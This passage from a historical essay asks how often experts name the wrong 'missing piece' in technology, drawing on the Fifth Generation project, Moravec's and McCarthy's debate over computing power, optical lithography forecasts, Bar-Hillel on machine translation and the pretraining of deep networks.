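On 5 June 1992 The New York Times reported that the project was "fizzling to a close", having missed many of its goals and produced little that Japan's computer industry wanted. The story, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, quotes Fuchi as saying that critics had once called the project too reckless and now complained that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals". The newspaper also blamed Japan's habit of sticking to its plans, since the computer industry had changed direction in the meantime. Bibel considered this persistence one of the project's strengths.

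ICOT's own summary, *Achievements of the FGCS Project*, maintains that the evaluation proved ICOT had established the basic technologies for large-scale parallel knowledge processing, and that simply extending conventional computers could not have produced them. The second claim was premature because the comparison Clark asked for was still missing.

The foreign evaluators were mostly enthusiastic, but they weren't neutral. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, described how members of the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another at the evaluation workshop, praised the project and urged MITI to extend ICOT's life. He and Clark had both helped to shape KL1, which makes Shapiro's reservations more telling. He thought ICOT had met its technological goals, but that its applications demonstrated the practicality of the approach and "not its conclusive superiority". He and other supporters had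 expected that after ten years its superiority would be beyond doubt and commercial applications would be well on their way.

Shapiro attributed the shortfall to the hardware and software taking most of the time, and to ICOT writing its applications in an artificial setting instead of leaving them to people who needed them. Feigenbaum and colleagues also found that the applications had never gone beyond demonstrations. They concluded that the Japanese manufacturers lost interest partly for this reason and partly because ICOT relied entirely on a language outside the mainstream.

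Another defence is that foreigners invented the goals the project failed to meet. *The Japanese Threat*, an unsigned history from kube-dojo, reports that Fuchi later recalled the early coverage as sensational. Writers abroad often described a ten-year effort to build machines that would translate languages and reason almost like people. Fuchi had indeed said in 1983 that the project was basic research with no commercial objectives.

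This is partly fair, but people close to the project encouraged the bigger hopes. The American logician J. A. Robinson (1983), in *Logic Programming*, apologized to his audience for not speaking Japanese and said that a Fifth Generation computer might help him do it next time. He was presumably half joking. Fuchi (1987) was serious when he said, in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, that the project would supply basic technologies for future systems, including machine translation systems, and that logic programming was extremely well suited to natural language. It would be unfair to judge ICOT by what American newspapers feared, but ICOT did define its purpose as knowledge processing and named some of the tasks.

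The project's successes in programming languages have lasted. Ian Foster of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States told Ueda that Swift, his group's language for large parallel computations (unrelated to Apple's), is concurrent logic programming "in another guise". Ueda also traces X10, a language IBM designed for supercomputers, to relatives of KL1. Shapiro's *GLP* (2026) is a new concurrent logic programming language for AI. The New York Times, in an otherwise gloomy story, granted that the project had trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. Tokyo Weekender adds that advances in parallel processing, which modern AI relies on, owe something to the project, but it gives no example of a modern chip or AI system descended from ICOT's work.

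Ueda thinks that 25 years later it was still too early to judge the project's ideas, and that nobody can compare a project of this size with its alternatives. He has a point about the influence of a programming language, which may take decades to appear. But by 2018 there had been plenty of time to see whether logic programming on parallel machines would transform knowledge processing.

### Which bet went wrong?

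ICOT bet on special hardware, on logic programming as the language connecting knowledge processing to parallel computers, and on inference as the core of intelligence. All three bets failed, though to different degrees.

The special hardware turned out to be unnecessary. General-purpose processors were a good substitute, and they improved faster than a small institute could redesign its own.

The language did better than its reputation suggests. Knowledge processing and parallel hardware did need something to connect them, and ICOT used the language to run an operating system and a theorem prover on parallel machines. That is decent evidence that some form of logic programming could make the connection. But it required giving up automatic search, so programmers had to write by hand the search that Prolog was supposed to do for them. A Prolog supporter can argue that ICOT should have kept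 automatic search and confined it to one part of the system. ICOT's record doesn't rule this out, although such a system would still have needed another language for everything that interacts with the outside world.

The project also assumed that intelligence is mainly inference over stated knowledge. ICOT described "logical inference using knowledgebases" as the kernel function of future knowledge processing. Ueda calls the period the era of the physical symbol system hypothesis, the view that manipulating symbols is enough to produce intelligence. On that view, a machine that makes thousands of times more inferences per second should be much more capable.

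A little arithmetic shows why this doesn't follow. If a search offers $b$ choices at every step, looking $d$ steps ahead means examining up to $b^d$ possibilities. A machine that is $s$ times faster can therefore look further ahead in the same time by only

$$\frac{\log s}{\log b} \text{ steps.}$$

Between PSI-I and PIM/m, ICOT raised speed by a factor of about 5,700. With ten choices at each step, that lets a machine search fewer than four steps deeper in the same time, and even with two choices, only about twelve. Knowing which choices to ignore would help far more. In many everyday problems, that depends on the sort of background knowledge Cyc's staff were trying to write down, which a faster inference machine doesn't supply.

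Some people called it a mistake to rely solely on logic. Philip Treleaven (1992) replied in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the planners had no alternative, since neural networks were "a good seven years away". This is a good defence of the planners' judgment in 1982, but it doesn't make their diagnosis correct. Ringwood did consider neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units. He granted that they were naturally parallel and free of the memory bottleneck, but he wasn't satisfied with them because nobody could explain why a network gave a particular answer. Lenat made the same complaint about language models decades later.

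Today's language models are neural networks trained on thousands of processors in parallel, and they translate and answer questions in ordinary language. They do much of what the planners meant by knowledge processing, without a logic language to connect it to the hardware. On the larger claim, Fuchi was right that there was a gap between knowledge processing and parallel computers, but wrong that logic programming was the missing link. His defenders can still say, with Shapiro, that the applications never had a proper trial. But ICOT had released its software for free in 1992 and soon afterwards made KL1 run on ordinary computers, so anyone who needed such applications could have tried to build them.

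Treleaven also wrote that changing every "logic" in the Fifth Generation plan to "neural networks" would make it almost identical to the plans for Real World Computing, the government's next programme.

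## Was computing power a missing piece that was named correctly?

Six years before the Fifth Generation project began, Hans Moravec, a robotics student at Stanford, proposed a simpler explanation for AI's slow progress. He argued that computers were about a million times too slow. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) called the shortfall "a major distorting influence in current work" and expected electronics to close it within ten years. We can test his diagnosis more cleanly than the ones about common sense and logic programming because he gave a quantity and a date, and named something manufacturers could deliver.

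### A million PDP-10s

Moravec reached his figure in two ways, the first of which started from the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a picture of a million points, updated ten times a second. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges. He therefore assumed that the brain applies a thousand operations to each picture, or 10,000 a second.

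The standard computer in AI laboratories was the PDP-10. It took at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points, which is a sixteenth of a million, so a full picture would take 160 seconds. Keeping up with the eye would require

$$10{,}000 \times 160 = 1.6 \text{ million PDP-10s.}$$

Moravec then cut this to 100,000, since a program needn't apply every operation to every part of every picture.

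For the second estimate, he measured computing power by how many different states a machine could reach in a second, expressed in bits. He assumed that the nervous system has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not, and that each can change a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. Every microsecond, a PDP-10 picks one of 32 instructions, one of 16 registers and one of 262,144 memory locations, which takes 27 bits to specify. That gives 27 million bits per second, which he reduced to 8.5 million because many sequences of instructions end in the same result. The ratio of the nervous system's figure to the PDP-10's is nearly 5 million, which he called about a million.

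He thought $1,000 could already buy a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, and that the cost of computing would fall a thousandfold in ten years. He therefore forecast that by about 1986 a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain. This forecast was badly wrong. According to figures he published later, $1,000 bought roughly the speed of one PDP-10 in 1990, so a million dollars still bought the speed of only about a thousand PDP-10s.

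Moravec compared AI with aviation. Birds had shown that flight was possible, he wrote, but flight without enough power for the weight is "heartbreakingly difficult", whereas "with enough power anything will fly". He thought designers should refine their aerodynamics after some experience with poor aeroplanes. His example of too little power was Langley's steam-powered aircraft. This is an odd choice, because Langley's steam model flew and the machine that failed had a powerful petrol engine. The comparison works better as a claim about timing, which is how Kokotajlo later used it.

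### McCarthy's nine-hour test

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (file dated 29 May 1976), John McCarthy responded to Moravec's call for a million times more processing power. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times more. He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the increase Moravec wanted.

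McCarthy objected most sharply to Moravec's statement that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known and merely ran too slowly. He called this "simply false" and proposed a check. By Moravec's own numbers, fully processing one picture would take a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The KL-10, a newer PDP-10 model, could do the job in about nine hours. If AI lacked only speed, Moravec should have been able to leave a program running overnight and have it make sense of a picture by morning.

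He had no such program to show. This is strong evidence against any claim that computing power was the last missing piece, because a computer that is just too slow would still finish the task eventually.

Moravec gave a partial answer in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978). The program he was writing to steer a vehicle by television camera needed several minutes for each picture. He often had to process tens of pictures to tell whether a change had helped, so one trial took hours. Many promising ideas would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower, so he couldn't reasonably try them. A shortage of computing power therefore also slows the search for ideas. McCarthy's test doesn't address this, since a researcher might need thousands of nine-hour runs to discover the right program.

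### The estimate of 1998

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, redid the calculation using twenty more years of robot vision. The retina processes about ten images a second and makes about a million edge and motion detections in each. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives

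$$10 \times 10^6 \times 100 \times 10^5 = 10^{14} \text{ instructions per second,}$$

or 100 million MIPS. He expected home computers to reach this before 2030.

As a check, he noted that IBM's Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS when playing chess. That is one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply that fraction of his brain's power to chess. But he gave no separate evidence for the fraction, so the check adds little support for his figure.

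Moravec also explained why AI had progressed so slowly. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Budgets had shrunk and the number of researchers had grown, so researchers moved to cheaper and cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Their computers started to improve after 1990, and programs began to read text, recognize speech and drive cars cross-country. If he was right, AI didn't get the computing power he had called for until long after 1976.

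The economist Robin Hanson wasn't convinced. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he pointed out that Moravec's examples of success came from chess, images, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because these fields seemed to need too much processing power. Those researchers, like Lenat, had chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge, and faster computers might not help with those.

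In reply, Moravec narrowed "anything will fly" to a claim about a bottleneck, which is much easier to defend. He considered computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under existing circumstances, but he was sure that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody gave a few researchers enormous computers overnight. He also doubted that ten researchers with supercomputers could do enough trial and error to replace a thousand with ordinary machines.

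Anders Sandberg, another commentator, questioned Moravec's estimate. He compared neurons instead of volume and estimated that the brain was only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's estimate was too low, but a smaller ratio would make it too high. He also made a separate estimate from the signals passing between columns of neurons in the cortex.

| Estimate | Basis | MIPS |
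|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Neurons switching on and off | about 1 million |
| Moravec, 1998 | Volume of the brain relative to the retina | 100 million |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Number of neurons relative to the retina | 1 million to 10 million |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between columns of the cortex | 10 billion |

The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest. Moravec said computers were doubling in power every year by then, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase takes about 13 years. Luck could easily determine whether a forecast based on any one of these figures was right or off by a decade.

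### When AI systems passed the estimates

Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to have more than enough computing power for a human mind by about 2008, though he thought their owners would have better uses for them than AI research. AI developers got that much computing power later.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its main measure is MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with scores adjusted so that random guessing scores zero. A model from a major developer first reached 15% in January 2023, after training that used about $10^{23.1}$ arithmetic operations. A computer running at the speed Moravec estimated for the brain in 1998 would need 40 years to perform that many.

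If the training took two months, the hardware ran about 240 times as fast as Moravec's estimate for the human brain and more than 20 billion times as fast as a PDP-10. The two months is only a guess, and an arithmetic operation isn't quite the same as an instruction, but the margins are so large that neither matters much. By early 2023 at the latest, AI developers had passed both Moravec's million-fold increase and McCarthy's billion-fold one.

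Judging by the 15% score, passing Moravec's estimate did not by itself produce human-level AI. The compute used for the best-scoring models then grew nearly 5,000-fold further by early 2025.

Moravec had partly foreseen the difference between training a system and running it. In 1998 he expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, then copy the results into each machine. His 1976 plan had no training step and relied on people writing programs in high-level languages, which he called probably the quickest route to human equivalence.

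### How much of the progress came from compute?

Researchers measure improvements in algorithms by the compute they save. A new method that gets the same result with a tenth of the compute counts as a tenfold gain, as if the developer had bought ten times as many chips.

On this measure, Mertens and colleagues found that compute contributed the most to the performance of frontier models. Methods shared across the industry improved about 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, compared with nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute. The researchers estimate that compute accounted for 77% of the performance of the best early model and 88% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of the period studied. On a test of difficult mathematics, the share was lower and fell slightly, from 75% to 73%.

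Below the frontier, algorithms mattered much more. By the end of the period, a major developer could reach the same 15% score with a fiftieth of the compute. Across all 809 models, differences in compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Some companies got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did, and efficiency also varied widely between models from the same company.

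These percentages depend on how the researchers count compute. Mertens and colleagues multiply a model's size by the amount of text it trained on, so training on more text counts as adding compute. Better text counts as efficiency specific to the company or model. The formula also leaves out the computation a model does while answering, so improvements from longer reasoning would look like better algorithms.

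Other estimates give algorithms a larger role. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes roughly half as much progress to algorithms as to growth in compute, but warns that the two grew together and are hard to separate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the efficiency gain for Meta's Llama models at fivefold (with a range of twofold to tenfold) or eightfold a year, depending on the method. The estimate from Mertens and colleagues works out at roughly threefold a year for methods the whole industry shared.

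The Llama calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at any scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed. Together, the innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

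The missing gains seem to appear only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They calculate that it needed about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's models. Extrapolating to 2023, they attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they can explain (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

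This is a very long extrapolation, since their largest models had under 30 million adjustable numbers. If it's even roughly right, though, nobody can divide the credit cleanly between compute and algorithms, because the transformer and large amounts of compute were complements, each worth far more to a developer who also had the other.

The contribution of data is even harder to measure. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that better selection of training text reduced the compute needed by at most a factor of three, but they call these estimates highly uncertain and leave them out of their totals. Mertens and colleagues count the amount of text as part of compute and its quality as part of efficiency, so neither study measures data's contribution separately.

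### Necessary, the main limit, or enough?

The case that AI needed far more computing power is very strong. Among major developers' models that reached that 15% score, the one trained with the least computation took about $10^{21.4}$ operations, which would take a PDP-10 some 80 million years. McCarthy believed that the computers of 1976 were already good enough. Half a century of work has produced no sign of the vastly better program that would prove him right, though somebody might still find one. Moravec argued in *Ripples and Puddles* that McCarthy's belief can seem plausible for reasoning but is "preposterous for sensing", because the raw data from eyes and ears is enough to overwhelm a computer.

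Moravec was also largely right that computing power determined the pace of progress, at least for the leading models of recent years. The evidence is weaker for the decades before 1990. His account of researchers stuck at 1 MIPS fits the slow progress, but so would a shortage of ideas, and Hanson's objection means that we can't use the successes in chess and speech to tell which explanation is right. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence* that reaching the top in chess took "a handful of good ideas" along with a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

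Moravec correctly named computing power as a bottleneck in advance, but it wasn't decisive, because a faster computer alone would not have made the programs of 1976 intelligent. The programs that finally used that power learned from enormous amounts of digital text, with designs nobody had in 1976. Their success doesn't refute McCarthy's doubt about the ideas of his time, because developers changed the ideas as well as the speed of the computers.

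Samuel Albanie, who evaluates AI systems, gives Moravec more credit. In *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025), he calls the thesis the "Compute Theory of Everything". He used to design computer vision systems by hand at Oxford, until in early 2021 a simple system with far more training compute beat his approach. He expects progress to continue because so much new hardware is coming. His experience is good evidence about vision, but vision is on Hanson's list of fields that people already knew were short of processing power. Albanie also pictures the symbolic AI researchers obsessing over lift-to-drag ratios when they needed a massive engine. But the Wrights cared a good deal about that ratio, and their engine could not have kept them in the air if the ratio had been half as high.

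Bill Benzon, who has written about symbolic and neural computation since the 1980s, disagreed with Albanie in a blog post, *The compute theory of everything* (2026). He accepts that compute is necessary but thinks the design of language models has limits that more compute won't fix. He thinks many problems need step-by-step symbolic processing as well as pattern recognition, and points to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a search through possible moves with a neural network that judges positions. AlphaZero shows that design matters, but it is weaker evidence that scaling will stop working, since both its search and its network improve with more compute.

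McCarthy conceded that the shortest path might include a million-fold increase in processing power. This allowed for the new ideas that also turned out to be necessary, and it has held up better than his doubts about the hardware or Moravec's slogan about flight.

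## How often is the named bottleneck the wrong one, and why do experts choose it?

Nobody knows how often experts name the wrong bottleneck. We can't find out by collecting more cases like Cyc and the Fifth Generation, because people remember those projects largely because confident experts were publicly wrong. Correct diagnoses tend to go unnoticed in accounts of how something was built.

James Watt knew that his steam engine needed a more accurately bored cylinder than anyone could then make. His first engine had a tin cylinder hammered against a block of hardwood, with felt, paper and oiled rags filling the gaps around the piston. John Wilkinson's boring mill later produced cylinders that were accurate enough. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, writes that the engine became commercially practicable once this mill was in use. Watt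 had correctly identified a missing piece, apparently a decisive one, but hardly anyone cites him as a good forecaster.

Rosenberg's paper contains many more such hits because he was looking for problems that had led to inventions. He admits that historical examples "by themselves prove nothing". A collection of examples can badly mislead readers about how often experts are right. Suppose experts are right about 800 of 1,000 bottlenecks. If historians write up a quarter of the misses but only one in fifty of the hits, readers will find 50 misses and 16 hits, and may conclude that experts are wrong three times out of four.

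A fair sample would start from predictions instead of outcomes. A researcher could take every article from one year of several engineering journals, pull out each statement that names a main obstacle, and only then look up what happened. She would have to keep the dull statements and those about technologies that never worked, but drop any that were too vague to score. She would also need to separate wrong diagnoses from cases where the project simply ran out of money, since, as Rosenberg notes in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, innovating firms have historically had high failure rates.

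### Fifteen years of forecasts about the limits of light

The closest thing to such a sample comes from chip-making. In optical lithography, chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned plate (the mask) onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical (the resist). Finer patterns make faster chips. From 1977 onwards, experts kept saying that light was close to its limit and that X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, would soon replace it. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994 working paper; journal article 1995) plotted these forecasts against what optical machines later achieved. Henderson had studied the industry for two years and interviewed more than a hundred people. By 1994, experts had been predicting the end of optical lithography for about fifteen years, and it still dominated production.

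The forecasts rested on two standard formulas:

$$R = \frac{k_1\lambda}{N} \qquad\qquad D = \frac{k_2\lambda}{N^2}$$

Here $R$ is the smallest feature the machine can print, $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, and $N$ is the numerical aperture, a measure of the lens's size. $D$ is the depth of focus, how much the wafer's height can vary before the image blurs. The number $k_1$ depends on the lens, the resist and how well the factory controls its process, and $k_2$ is 0.5.

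A bigger lens prints finer features but reduces the depth of focus even faster. In the late 1970s $k_1$ was about 1, and chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. If we set $D = 3R$, the wavelength cancels out and the largest usable lens has

$$N = \frac{k_2}{3k_1} \approx 0.167.$$

Experts doubted that anyone could use light with a wavelength much below 0.24 microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). Dividing 0.24 by 0.167 gives a limit of 1.44 microns.

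This looks like a law of physics, but the 3 and the $k_1$ describe what people in factories could manage at the time. Both changed. By the early 1990s leading manufacturers had learned to work with a depth of focus no larger than the feature itself, and better resists and process control had brought $k_1$ down to about 0.8 in production. Putting these values into the same formulas gives very different limits:

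| Depth of focus required | $k_1$ | Largest usable lens ($N$) | Smallest feature at 240 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the feature | 1.0 | 0.167 | 1.44 microns |
| Same as the feature | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.48 microns |
| Same as the feature | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.31 microns |

Experts considered optics a mature science, so they thought it unlikely that anyone would build the bigger lenses that were still needed. But Nikon and Canon, Japanese companies with long experience in optics, entered the industry in the early 1980s and made a series of breakthroughs that took years to reach their Western rivals.

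X-ray machines had the short wavelength, but their masks were fragile and had to be the same size as the final pattern, whereas optical masks could be five times larger. Powerful X-ray sources were almost prohibitively expensive. Engineers had also designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 a replacement for light had to come within about 0.1 microns. IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

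Henderson attributes the mistake to years of small improvements, which had led engineers to take the lenses, the resists and their customers' habits for granted and so to mistake current performance for an absolute limit. She adds that if X-rays had taken over on schedule, historians could have explained the change from the wavelength formula, and nobody would have noticed that the limit depended on factory habits. Some of the correct forecasts in any sample are probably lucky in this way.

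Her study doesn't give an error rate. Experts who share the same assumptions make the same mistakes, so fifteen years of forecasts may contain only two or three separate errors. And optical lithography attracts attention because it lasted longer than experts predicted.

Even Henderson repeated a new limit, which the experts of 1994 put at about 0.2 microns. This implied that something else would replace light in the most advanced production within three or four years. According to SemiWiki, an industry website, X-ray lithography rested mostly on the false belief that light would stop at 0.25 microns, and light later reached the 14-nanometre generation of chips, whose printed features are larger than the name suggests. Chipmakers did not adopt a far shorter wavelength, extreme ultraviolet, for their finest layers until the late 2010s.

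### What the industry's roadmaps recorded

The industry's roadmaps are in one respect closer to a fair sample, because their planners listed the dull requirements as well as the famous ones, years ahead. According to Semiconductor Digest, a white box in the international roadmap's tables meant that solutions existed, yellow meant that people were pursuing them, and red meant "no known solutions". Engineers called the red boxes "red bricks", and a run of them the "red brick wall".

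Nobody seems to have published a count of how many red boxes engineers solved on time, and such a count would be hard to interpret. In *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng (2002) gives an alternative definition of a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars of research and development. Planners who mark a box red are therefore partly asking people to spend money on it. If a solution then arrives on time, the red box may have been a false alarm, or it may have been a correct diagnosis that people acted on. Kahng's slides also show that the planners moved some targets earlier and others later between the 1999 and 2001 editions, so a missed date doesn't always mean the same thing.

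The roadmaps' lists of remedies are easier to judge. An early American workshop, planning for features of 0.35 microns by 1993, included X-rays among its options. The National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps* reports that the industry did not decide until 1994 to make those features with the ultraviolet light it already used. Griff Resor, writing in a trade magazine, recalls a later plan that put the end of optical lithography six years away, but says it "didn't last long". The 1999 roadmap listed up to five technologies for features of 100 nanometres and seven for 70. Semiconductor Digest's *So many options, so little time* complained that no equipment maker could afford to develop them all, and that the planners had overlooked how much further engineers could extend optical lithography.

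In all of these plans, the planners underestimated the existing technology. That is decent evidence of a persistent bias in lithography, but we can't infer from one industry how common the bias is elsewhere.

### Two diagnoses from computing

In two shorter cases, experts went wrong in different ways. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) that translation programs lacked knowledge of the world. Half a century later, many researchers thought neural networks with many layers needed a special procedure to prepare each layer before the main training. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) still listed this procedure among the most commonly used approaches.

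| Date | Diagnosis | Outcome | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Translation programs lack world knowledge, and nobody can supply it | Language models later learned much of it from text | Right about the gap, wrong that nothing could fill it |
| 2006 to about 2012 | Deep neural networks need layer-by-layer pretraining | From 2010 researchers trained deep networks without it | The component was useful but not needed |

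Bar-Hillel's example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who finds the toy box he was looking for. Readers know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen, so they choose the right meaning at once. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same. When colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, he replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". One of his reasons was that people know an unlimited number of facts by inference. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on.

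Bar-Hillel was also answering Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation. Weaver thought a program could settle the meaning of any word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel objected that this works only for readers who already understand the subject. He was right. Language models can make such good use of the surrounding words because they have already trained on an enormous amount of other text. Yet *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the survey to which he attached this argument, has a section criticizing people who overestimated statistics, which is roughly the approach that eventually worked. An earlier version of the argument (Bar-Hillel 1959) included "machines that will learn to translate" among the problems worth investigating, so he did not rule out learning as a subject for research.

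His practical advice held up better than his claim about imaginable programs. He said high-quality, fully automatic translation was out of reach for the foreseeable future, and that developers should instead build systems with a human editor. Oettinger (1963), another researcher in the field, broadly agreed. As late as 2016, the best program in the Winograd competition did little better than guessing on sentences that needed this kind of knowledge.

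The pretraining case began with a real difficulty. A deep network learns from errors at its output, which the training procedure passes back through all the layers, and the result can depend heavily on the network's initial settings. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) explains the remedy that researchers introduced in 2006 and 2007. They trained one layer at a time, starting next to the input, and had each new layer learn the patterns in the output of the layer below. Each layer then had a clear task of its own, and the main training started from better settings. (The pretraining of today's language models is different, because developers train the whole network at once.)

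*Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, reports that several groups had by then trained very deep networks without pretraining, and asks why nobody had discovered this earlier. The groups used graphics processors, which let them train for longer, along with more labelled examples, better initial settings, a simpler function inside each unit, and dropout (switching off units at random during training). None of these changes alone replaced pretraining. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) adds that pretraining, though no longer necessary, still made networks easier to train and better on new data. Researchers had therefore found a real problem and a remedy that worked, and were wrong only if they believed it was the only remedy.

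### What draws attention to the wrong gap

Rosenberg asked why firms look for improvements in particular directions when a saving anywhere would raise their profits. He answered that some problems are hard to ignore once machines have to work together. In the early 1890s, bicycle makers started shaping the outside of wheel hubs with a tool so fast that the drills for the inside couldn't keep up. Anyone in the workshop could see which job was holding up the other, and the makers adopted a faster drill with an oil channel to cool its cutting edge.

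That method works well in a factory that is already running, but it is less reliable when fixing the visible weakness reveals others. In 1900 Frederick Taylor and his associates demonstrated a new steel for cutting tools in Paris. It cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, when the previous maximum for heavy cuts had been 18 to 22. But existing lathes were too weak to withstand the strain and too slow in their other parts, so manufacturers had to redesign the frame, transmission and controls.

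When a device has never worked, people mostly see the shortcomings of the parts they can already test. Would-be aviators could test an engine on a bench, but they had to fly to find out how badly their machines balanced. Dramatic failures also attract attention. Rosenberg notes that fires at sea almost always led to a rush of patent applications for devices to prevent them.

Noticing that part of a system lags doesn't tell engineers what problem to solve. TU Delft's *Systems approach* (2010), a set of lecture slides, describes a reverse salient, Hughes's term for the lagging part, as a vaguely defined set of nuisances that people may interpret differently, and gives traffic congestion as an example. One commuter wants wider roads and another wants trains. Hughes's history of electrification, *Networks of power*, pairs the lag with the problem to solve in a chapter title, "Reverse Salients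 and Critical Problems". Thomas Edison's electricity network shows why defining the problem matters. Sending his low-voltage direct current over long distances cost too much, so he tried a three-wire system, different arrangements of generators, and storage batteries. These helped, but a rival system that used alternating current solved the problem. Edison had identified the right gap but looked for a remedy only within direct current.

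People are also drawn to bottlenecks they can measure, such as resolution. According to Pease, researchers had drawn lines less than 100 nanometres wide with electron beams by 1960, and managed a 10-nanometre feature three years later. In the 1970s and 1980s several chipmakers spent many millions of dollars on electron beams and X-rays, mainly because both had better resolution than light. But a fine electron beam draws slowly, and a chip factory also needs speed. Electron beams, proposed as a substitute for light, ended up making the masks for optical machines, as Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography* describes.

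Bar-Hillel warned translation researchers against a similar mistake, that of thinking the work is nearly done because a program has ruled out most of the possible translations. A program might cut the English renderings of a 20-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about 80 and still leave four words with three possible meanings each ($3^4 = 81$), and those four may be the hard ones. He compared this to the "80% fallacy", the belief that the last 20% of a job takes a quarter of the effort of the first 80%, when it can take many times more.

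A measurable bottleneck can be a real one. Moravec chose computing power, which he could measure, and AI did need far more of it. But if people mostly consider what they can measure, their agreement on a measurable bottleneck is weak evidence that it matters more than other bottlenecks.

Experts may also prefer gaps that their own tools can fill, though the evidence for this is thinner. In the chapter *The System Must Be First*, Hughes observes that inventors such as Edison and Sperry thought of their systems mainly as hardware, although people and organizations were components too. In lithography, the companies that improved the lenses already knew about lenses. But beliefs about the bottleneck can also shape which tools an expert builds. Lenat believed that knowledge was the missing piece and spent his career building tools to encode it. Favouring one's own tools can even lead to the right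 answer. Wilbur Wright, who named balance and steering as the missing piece in flight, made bicycles, which also depend on both.

### The other four components

Experts would often be wrong about the last missing piece even without any of these biases. Suppose a device needs five components, all of them complements, and one visibly falls short. An engineer fixes it. The device will now work only if the other four are good enough. If each has an 80% chance of being good enough, independently of the others, the chance that all four are is

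$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41.$$

If each of the other four parts has a 50% chance of being fine, the chance that all four are fine is $0.5^4$, or about 6%. The engineer was right about the visible gap in both cases, and at 80% she was also right that each of the other parts was probably fine. But even at 80%, she would be wrong more often than not if she called her component the last missing piece. To have an even chance of being right, she would need to be 84% sure of each of the other parts. To be 90% sure of the whole device, she would need to be more than 97% sure of each.

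These probabilities are invented, so 41% is not an estimate of how often experts are right. Nor can anyone lower the answer just by dividing the parts more finely. If "wings" has an 80% chance and we split it into shape and structure, each needs a chance of about 89% to leave the wings as likely to work as before. The result does depend heavily on how the parts are related:

| Assumption about the other four components | 80% each | 50% each |
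|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 6% |
| All good enough together, or none | 80% | 50% |
| Half the shortfalls fixed by the time the named part arrives | 66% | 32% |
| Strength elsewhere can make up for one shortfall | 82% | 31% |

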